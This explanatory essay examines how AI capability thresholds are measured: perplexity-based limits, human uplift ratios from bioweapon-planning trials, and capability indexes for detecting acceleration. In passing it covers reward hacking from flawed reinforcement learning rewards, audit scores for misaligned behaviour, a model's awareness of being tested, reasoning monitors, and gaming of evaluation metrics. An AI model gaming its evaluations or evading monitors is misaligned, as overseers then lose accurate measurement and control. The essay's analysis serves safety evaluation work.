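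Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and here it is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. OpenAI's chart gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. Lower numbers are better on both scales, and because perplexity rises whenever loss rises, a cutoff on one is also a cutoff on the other. For example, a loss limit of 0.70 is the same as a perplexity limit of about 2.01.

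### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark of general intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or, equivalently, compress a very large body of data. He thinks surprising new capabilities mainly emerge from progress in compression, so perplexity could be used to measure general intelligence.

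The measure has some practical advantages over a set of tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), summarises Pachocki's reasons: it covers a broad range of ability in one number, it stays difficult as models improve, unlike benchmarks, and it could give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also take the measurement before reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results and may bring its own risks.

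Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for loss on held-out text from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026.

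Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss kept falling at the recent rate from 0.732, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. This forecast concerns only the loss, so it doesn't require equal intervals of ability. Pachocki doesn't predict what the capabilities would be, writing, "I don't know what [they] will be". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

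Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki did not specify the first limit. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new capabilities will appear, and someone would still have to turn it into a cutoff.

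### Models that loss and a capability index rank differently

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own record of it, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

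Four OpenAI models are an example. The table gives the losses OpenAI measured for them and their scores, as reported by 机器之心, on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

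GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. Among GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 has the best loss but only the third-best index score. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which both scored higher on the index. The mismatch is smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

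The two measures rank the models differently because they apply to different stages of training. Loss is measured on the base model, before reinforcement learning, and the index is measured on the finished model. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and Pachocki notes in his post that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss over an even longer period, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. If loss were a complete measure of capability, OpenAI would have made hardly any progress in those years.

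The index is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous models are relative to each other. Reinforcement learning tends to help most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and these are also convenient to put in the benchmarks that make up the index. Some of o3's lead over GPT-4.5 might therefore reflect the choice of tests. Kaplan's objection still holds, whatever the exact gap, as long as o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 in the ways that a limit is meant to control. That seems very likely for tasks such as hacking that take many steps of reasoning.

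Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would miss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace would remain if the loss never improved.

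Ivanov concludes that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result carries over to the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would presumably work harder on everything else, so the remaining progress might be faster than in his data. His formula accounts for 90% of the variation in index scores, so loss evidently carries a good deal of information about capability when the model's release date is also known.

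### Gaming and the shift to reinforcement learning

Kaplan's other two drawbacks concern how developers would respond to a limit. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, without making the finished product worse. To look worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch that.

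In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. No company would do anything so obvious, but the example shows that a high loss does not put an upper bound on ability. A low loss on text the model hasn't seen is harder to fake, so loss is better evidence that a model has reached a threshold than that it hasn't, and a rule-out relies on evidence that it hasn't.

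A commenter on Davidmanheim's (2026) LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, wrote that perplexity would be very easy to game. Davidmanheim replied that it is probably harder to game than most other plausible measures, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a particular dataset would be trivial. He also agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient.

Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how even one assigns rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores by unwanted means. As evidence, he published results from automated audits of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. The score for misaligned behaviour fell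 from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest.

The evidence comes from only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better. Kaplan accepts the risk OpenAI found, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. But he thinks that better base models will also make better monitors, and that limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another point from the reply, that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models, so progress might be very fast once the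 limit was lifted.

### Why laboratories cannot share a cutoff on loss

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026, while OpenAI's best unreleased model is at 0.732. If these losses were compared directly, Claude 1 would appear far ahead of anything OpenAI has built since, and a common limit at 0.70 would have stopped Anthropic in 2023.

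Two scores can rank the same models differently partly because loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 60-character sentence equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 12. If the first model's developer splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the second's splits it into 16, the losses are 1.0 and 0.75. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.8 would stop only the second model, though neither is better at predicting the sentence.

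This part is fairly easy to fix. Dividing by characters gives 0.2 for both models, and several OpenAI employees, replying to the criticism, said that such an adjustment is not hard. The choice of text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's figures come from its own code, and a model trained on more code like it will predict it better. Changing the unit can't correct for that, and a different text might reverse the order of two models, just as a different mix of challenges did for A and B.

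A common cutoff would therefore require every company to test its base models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. Ivanov's study shows that this is feasible when a tester has access to the models. He adjusted for tokenization and used three collections of web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all dating from after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result was nearly the same on each. Losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly, so a limit based on one company's codebase would be harder to justify than one based on a broad collection.

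### What a limit on loss could still do

Many of these problems disappear within one company. Measurements of successive base models on the same text can show that pretraining is speeding up, and OpenAI's record shows this quite clearly. Mowshowitz considers the trend within one family of models the most important information at first, even if nobody can yet compare across companies. But OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The set of held-out text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the measurement may have produced the curve's shape, which Mowshowitz doubts.

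Pachocki proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so several critics of a limit on loss alone are arguing against something he did not propose. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around.

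A developer can use several measures without averaging them. It could agree to stop when a model's loss falls to 0.89 or its index score reaches 145, whichever happens first. Of the four OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 would meet the loss threshold and o3 the index threshold, while GPT-4o and o1 would meet neither. The developer wouldn't have to decide how much loss is worth one point of capability, but it would have to justify both thresholds. o1 scores 142.5 on the index, so lowering that threshold from 145 to 142 would stop o1 too.

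## What a multiple such as "2.5 times the uplift" means

A model can do well on a test by itself and still give a person little help. Threat simulations, also called human uplift trials, directly measure how much a model helps people. Developers often report the result as a multiple, and a cutoff can be set for that multiple. Few developers had published such trials by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven companies and listed a trial for only one of them, Anthropic.

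### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

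The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted average by the control average and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors in their plans.

Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at an acceptable level, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times. Anthropic considered this too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards.

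Anthropic has not published a derivation of the 2.8. When it used the same two figures for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote that they came from "further threat analysis" of what a "real-world" uplift trial would show. It also said that it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 analysis by Ho and Berg for Epoch AI, found the origin of the figures unclear. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, makes the broader complaint that companies usually don't explain why they think their results indicate safety.

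Before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, Anthropic also registered two cutoffs for the assisted group's average score. An average of 80% would indicate that the model had reached the threshold, and one below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Opus 4's 63% lies between them. These cutoffs use one group's average rather than a ratio of two scores, so they avoid several of the multiple's problems.

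### Where zero lies on a rubric

"2.5 times as many points" is meaningful as a comparison of points, just as it would be for a count of solved challenges. But the cutoff of 2.8 is meant to limit how much closer the model brings someone to a weapon. Zero points doesn't necessarily mean zero progress, so 2.5 times as many points may not mean 2.5 times as much progress.

Suppose 10 of the 100 points are for steps that everyone completes, such as naming a goal. These points don't measure how much the model helps, so another grader might reasonably leave them out. A third might add 10 more points of the same kind.

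| Rubric | Control | With Opus 4 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 25 | 63 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Without 10 points that everyone earns | 15 | 53 | 38 | 3.5 |
| With 10 more points that everyone earns | 35 | 73 | 38 | 2.1 |

The plans are the same in each row, but the model exceeds the 2.8 cutoff in the second. Removing 4 such points would be enough to exceed it, since 59 divided by 21 is 2.81. Converting the totals back to percentages would not help, because multiplying both scores by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. Deloitte's rubric is not public, so outsiders cannot check how many such points it contains.

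The ratio also depends on how the steps are weighted. Suppose half the points are for easy steps, on which the control group scores 40% and the assisted group 70%, and half are for hard steps, on which they score 10% and 56%. The averages are then 25% and 63%, as in the trial, and the ratio is about 2.5. If the hard steps counted for 60% of the points instead, the averages would be 22% and 61.6%, and the ratio would be 2.8.

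Changing the rubric substantially lowered one of Anthropic's multiples. In the original trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants from the contractor Sepal scored 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's own employees scored 27% and 57%. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 times, but the later system card put the same model at 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 in the same proportion, the result would have been about 3.5. We can't know whether it would have, but the 2.8 cutoff predated the updated rubric and needed a new justification when the rubric changed.

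The control group's score also limits how large the multiple can be. Ho and Berg point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible multiple in this trial was 4, so no model could have reached the upper cutoff. If the control group had scored 36%, even a perfect score in the assisted group would have been only 2.78 times as high, which is below the lower cutoff too. A more skilled control group or a better search engine can therefore make a model look safer.

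Anthropic also expressed its upper cutoff as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Ho and Berg suggest that raw uplift may be the difference between the two scores divided by the assisted score. That would be equivalent to the fivefold cutoff, because an increase from 20 to 100 gives 80/100, or 0.8. If raw uplift is just the difference, a control score of 25% would again require an assisted score above 100%.

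Anthropic saw an extreme case of a high control score in a small 2024 laboratory trial. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people attempted basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The trial found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. If nine in ten people succeed without help, no model can raise the success rate by more than a factor of 1.11.

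### Ratios, differences and odds

One can also compare 25% and 63% by subtracting, which gives 38 points, or by treating them as success rates and comparing the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 0.63/0.37, or 1.70, with the model and 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, without it, so the odds ratio is about 5.1. Reporting this as "5.1 times the uplift" would put Opus 4 above Anthropic's upper cutoff, while the ratio of scores puts it below the lower one.

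Statisticians like odds ratios partly because they have no ceiling. But using one here treats rubric averages as success rates, and a plan that earns 63% of the points has not succeeded 63% of the time. The calculation mainly shows that anyone setting a cutoff on a multiple has to specify which quantity is divided by which.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an odds ratio can be confused with a ratio of accuracies. The researchers gave novices computer-based biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did coding tasks either with or without them. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but describes the confidence interval,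 2.63 to 6.87, as one for an odds ratio. It also reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4.

The gap between 4.16 and 3.4 is fairly small because success was rare in both groups, and odds are close to probabilities when the probabilities are low. But at Anthropic's scores, the odds ratio is twice the ordinary ratio.

Whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference can also change which task a model appears to help with most. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test it rose from 0.104 to 0.413. The virology score rose by a larger multiple (5.4 against 4.0), but the pathogen score rose by more percentage points (31 against 23). Two developers with the same results could therefore worry about different abilities if one set cutoffs on multiples and the other on gains.

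### How sampling error carries into the ratio

Anthropic gives the control average as 25% ± 13% and the Opus 4 average as 63% ± 13%, without defining the ±. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants varied, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the average. It is unlikely to be the standard error of the average. With nine people, a standard error of 13 would mean a standard deviation of 39, and a group averaging 25 on a scale from 0 to 100 could vary that much only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or 100.

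If the ± is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the standard error of each average is 13 divided by the square root of 9, or about 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control average and 7% of the assisted average. The proportional error of the ratio is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two percentages, or about 19%. The 95% interval for the multiple then runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6.

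If the ± is half of a 95% interval, the same method gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not show which side of the cutoff Opus 4 was on. The control group is the main source of the uncertainty because its average is in the denominator. If its true average were 2.5 points lower, at 22.5% instead of 25%, the multiple would be 2.8. The assisted average would have to be 7 points higher to produce the same multiple.

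It is much clearer that Opus 4 helped. If the ± is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the 38-point difference is about 26 to 50 points, well above zero.

For Sonnet 4, the meaning of the undefined ± determines whether the interval for the multiple crosses the cutoff. The Sonnet 4 group scored 42% ± 11%, and Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the bar for stronger safeguards. If the ± is a standard deviation, the upper end of the interval is about 2.5, below the cutoff. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the upper end is about 3.0, above the cutoff.

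### Counting people who complete the task

Many of these difficulties disappear if the trial counts how many people complete the whole task. Zero then means that nobody succeeded, and adding easy steps to the marking scheme cannot change that. If 2% of people succeed without a model and 6% with it, it is meaningful to say that three times as many succeed with it. The 100% ceiling also matters little, because a rate of 2% can grow fiftyfold before reaching it.

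The multiple can differ greatly depending on whether it measures completed tasks or partial credit. Suppose a task has three independent steps, and a model raises the chance of completing each one from 25% to 63%. The average share of steps completed rises 2.5 times, but the chance of completing all three rises from 1.6% to 25%, which is 16 times. Anthropic described applying its real-world cutoffs to a text-based trial as conservative, because writing a plan does not require practical skill, access to materials or persistence. This is conservative if those obstacles make the real multiple smaller, but the three-step example shows how the real multiple could also be larger.

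Completions are a demanding measure, however. Every plan in the Opus 4 trial contained critical failures, so the count of plans without one would have been zero in every group, and the ratio between groups would have been undefined. Zero successes among ten people is also weak evidence that success is rare, since all ten would fail about 5% of the time even if the true success rate were 26%.

The largest laboratory trial so far had the same problem even with many more participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models, including Opus 4. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing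 the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people did in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 did in the internet-only group (6.6%).

The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The upper limit of 2.62 is just under Anthropic's 2.8, but a common approximation that works with the logarithm of the ratio gives an upper limit of 2.83.

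The interval is wide because its width depends mostly on the number of successes, and there were only nine. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters expected a smaller gap, from 12% to 27%, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect even that. At the observed success rates, a standard calculation shows that a study would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Each person would need up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, which is hard to arrange every time a company wants to release a new model.

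Easier tasks gave more precise results. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a ratio of 1.25 that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

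They also divided four of the tasks into steps and compared how far people got, using a method that relies only on the order of the steps and does not assume that every step is worth the same. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is better evidence that the models helped than the nine completions are. But it does not produce a multiple comparable with 2.8, because getting further through a protocol is not the same as finishing it.

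The pooled estimate of 1.4 is lower than Anthropic's 2.53, which gives some support to the idea that text-based trials overstate practical help. But the tasks and measures differed, and the laboratory result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

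### The multiple as one indicator among several

Anthropic's best reply to these criticisms is that it did not base its decision on the multiple alone. A strict rule would have cleared Opus 4, since 2.53 is less than 2.8. Anthropic instead treated the result as too close to 2.8 to be conclusive and considered it with other evidence. In two long virology tasks that the model performed alone, a score below 50% would have ruled out its having reached the threshold, and a score above 80% would have counted as evidence that it had. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days, noted substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Anthropic called the stronger safeguards precautionary, stressing that it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold but could not rule this out.

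The reply works well for Opus 4. An error in the multiple could hardly have led to weaker safeguards, because Anthropic had already chosen the stronger ones. Ho and Berg had doubts about the trial but judged the decision largely justified. The reply is less persuasive for Sonnet 4, because its multiple of 1.70 was part of the case for lighter safeguards. That figure is more robust in one respect, since everyone would have to earn about 16 of the control group's 25 points before the ratio reached 2.8. Anthropic also had other grounds, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. But the group with access to the model had used an earlier version that was probably less capable, and whether the interval stays below the cutoff depends on how the ± is defined.

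Some researchers would not reduce uplift to a single number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in rich detail how AI changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for them because regulators and designers do not currently need one unambiguous answer from such a study. But a company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards does need an answer, though it can get one from several kinds of evidence.

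Anthropic's later assessment of the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a developer could set a cutoff on the number of plans that expert graders judge both highly uplifted and credibly executable. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the assessment, no participant in an uplift trial produced such a plan. This cutoff would not depend on how many points the control group earned for the easy steps. It would still depend on where the graders draw the line for "credibly executable", and on having enough participants for a count of zero to be reassuring.

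## Whether capability indexes and task-length measures have equal units

Developers compare scores over time to judge whether AI progress is speeding up, and one of Anthropic's capability thresholds depends on a doubling in the rate of progress. A rate is a difference in scores divided by a length of time, so comparing two rates usually requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of capability. Most such comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon, which measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

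### How item response theory works

Both measures rely on item response theory, which educational testers developed for examinations. Its central formula gives the probability that a test-taker solves a task:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and only the gap between them affects the probability of success. If they are equal, the probability is 1/2. With a = 1, a model one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. With a = 2, a model only one unit above it succeeds 88% of the time. The graph of this probability against ability is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve.

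The odds of success are exp(a(θ − b)), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere on the scale, about 2.7 when a = 1.

Nobody observes θ, a or b directly, so a program searches for the values that make the actual results most probable. Suppose three tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a = 1, and a model solves the first two and fails the third. If its ability were 0, the probability of this pattern would be 0.73 × 0.5 × 0.73, or 0.27. At an ability of 2 it would be 0.23. The probability is highest, at 0.33, when the ability is about 0.8, so the program uses 0.8 as its estimate. In practice the program must estimate the difficulties at the same time, using all the test-takers' results on each task.

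### How the Epoch index joins many benchmarks

Epoch AI applies the formula to whole benchmarks, with the percentage score in place of the probability. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and a = 1 for both. A is then one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark and two units above A. B is therefore three units above the easy benchmark, where the formula predicts it would score 95%.

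Chains of this kind can place two models on one scale even if they share no benchmarks. This is very useful because developers stop running easy benchmarks and seldom test old models on new ones.

The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving every a. Epoch AI fixes both the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its table of scores, these two models have no confidence interval, while the interval for the original GPT-4 runs from about 115 to 133.

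These two reference points fix the zero and the unit, as on the Celsius scale, but they don't guarantee that the units are equal.

### Why the equal units depend on the chosen curve

For any strictly increasing function g, one can replace every ability θ with g(θ) and every difficulty b with g(b) without changing any predicted probability, provided the model undoes g before applying the logistic curve. The new numbers therefore fit the data exactly as well as the old ones, and no further testing of models could show which set is right.

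The exponential function provides a simple example. If u stands for exp(θ) and d for exp(b), the formula becomes:

P(success) = uᵃ/(uᵃ + dᵃ)

Three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced on the original scale. Their values of u are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so on the u scale the second gap is 2.7 times the first. The u scale is no less natural than the original. When a = 1, a model whose u is three times a task's d has three-to-one odds of succeeding at the task. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch originally wrote his version of the statistical model, in which all tasks share the same a, in this multiplicative form.

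If everyone agrees to keep the logistic curve and the difference θ − b, the index can be rescaled only by transformations of the form ax + c. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes this for a similar model. The index is therefore an interval scale only because of that agreement.

Under the agreement, a ten-point gain on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whether a model goes from 110 to 120 or from 150 to 160. But these two gains may differ greatly in how much they add to the harm a model could do or the research it could automate.

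Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units in this broader sense, so claims that a model was a big leap or a small increment lack a proper basis. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even occasional success would be transformative, and further increases in the success rate would matter much less. Lewis thinks benchmarks still put models in roughly the right order, which is what a single cutoff requires.

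### Anthropic's slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic began using the index to look for acceleration, starting with its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It built its own version from about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted the scores of its own best models against time, chose a breakpoint, and fitted one line to the models before it and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier slope, so a ratio of 1 means that the pace did not change.

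Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier slopes are almost the same, but the line after Opus 4.6 covers only two months and one new model. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope of that line would have been about a third lower.

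Anthropic's capability threshold concerns a doubling in the rate of progress, so the choice of breakpoint alone can put the slope ratio on either side of 2. The choice of scale can do the same. Suppose three models come out at equal time steps and score 100, 110 and 130:

| Scale | Scores | First gain | Second gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score s | 100, 110, 130 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
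| 2^(s/10) | 1,024, 2,048, 8,192 | 1,024 | 6,144 | 6 |
| 100 − 100 × 2^(−(s − 100)/10) | 0, 50, 87.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 0.75 |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, and each would fit the same benchmark results with a suitable curve. Progress doubled in speed on the original scale, became six times as fast on the second, and slowed down on the third.

The problem shrinks when the scores are close together. If the three scores were 109, 110 and 112, the original ratio would still be 2, and the ratio on the exponential scale would be about 2.2. Any smooth rescaling stretches the intervals just below and just above 110 by nearly the same factor, which cancels when one slope is divided by the other. A sharp bend in the trend is therefore good evidence of acceleration even without equal units. But a narrow range of scores includes very few models, so the random error is larger. Anthropic's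 earlier line spans several generations of models, so its slope has less random error but depends more on the scale.

One can also measure progress in time instead of points, as Anthropic's policy does when it defines a doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Suppose that at the earlier pace, the company's score would have risen from 100 to 110 in one year and to 120 in two, but it actually reaches 120 in one. The actual score after one year equals the baseline score after two, however the scores are rescaled.

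This comparison requires only that the scores rank models in the right order, provided that the baseline is known. In practice the baseline isn't known, because the newest models score higher than any model built at the earlier pace. Someone has to extrapolate the baseline to those higher scores, and the result depends on the scale, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

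### How the slope ratio entered Anthropic's decision

Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. When it refitted the index after removing whole families of benchmarks, the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. But few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score had large error bars.

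Another rough check is to compare Epoch's version of the index with Anthropic's. If both measure the same ability in equal units, the ratio between any two score gaps should be the same on each. Epoch's index scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 and o3 at 146.8, so the gap from o1 to o3 is 0.36 times the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. Anthropic's version scores them at 130, 142.5 and 149, which makes the ratio 0.52. Epoch's interval for o3, from 143.9 to 148.9, is wide enough to account for this difference, so it isn't strong evidence that the scales differ.

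Anthropic concluded that the upward bend was real but did not show that AI had doubled the pace of progress. The researchers behind the main advances said in interviews that they made them without significant help from AI. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity by about 4, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress because research also requires computing power. It also said that the slope reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, and that several early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated.

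Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a line fitted to models through Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of progress. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the line, well within the error, which supported the view that the jump was not yet a new trend. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score couldn't show whether the company's best models would keep improving at the faster pace.

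By November the evidence of acceleration was stronger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress on the index since October 2025 was also about twice as fast as before.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That reading is reasonable, but the range extends well below 2. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) also disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

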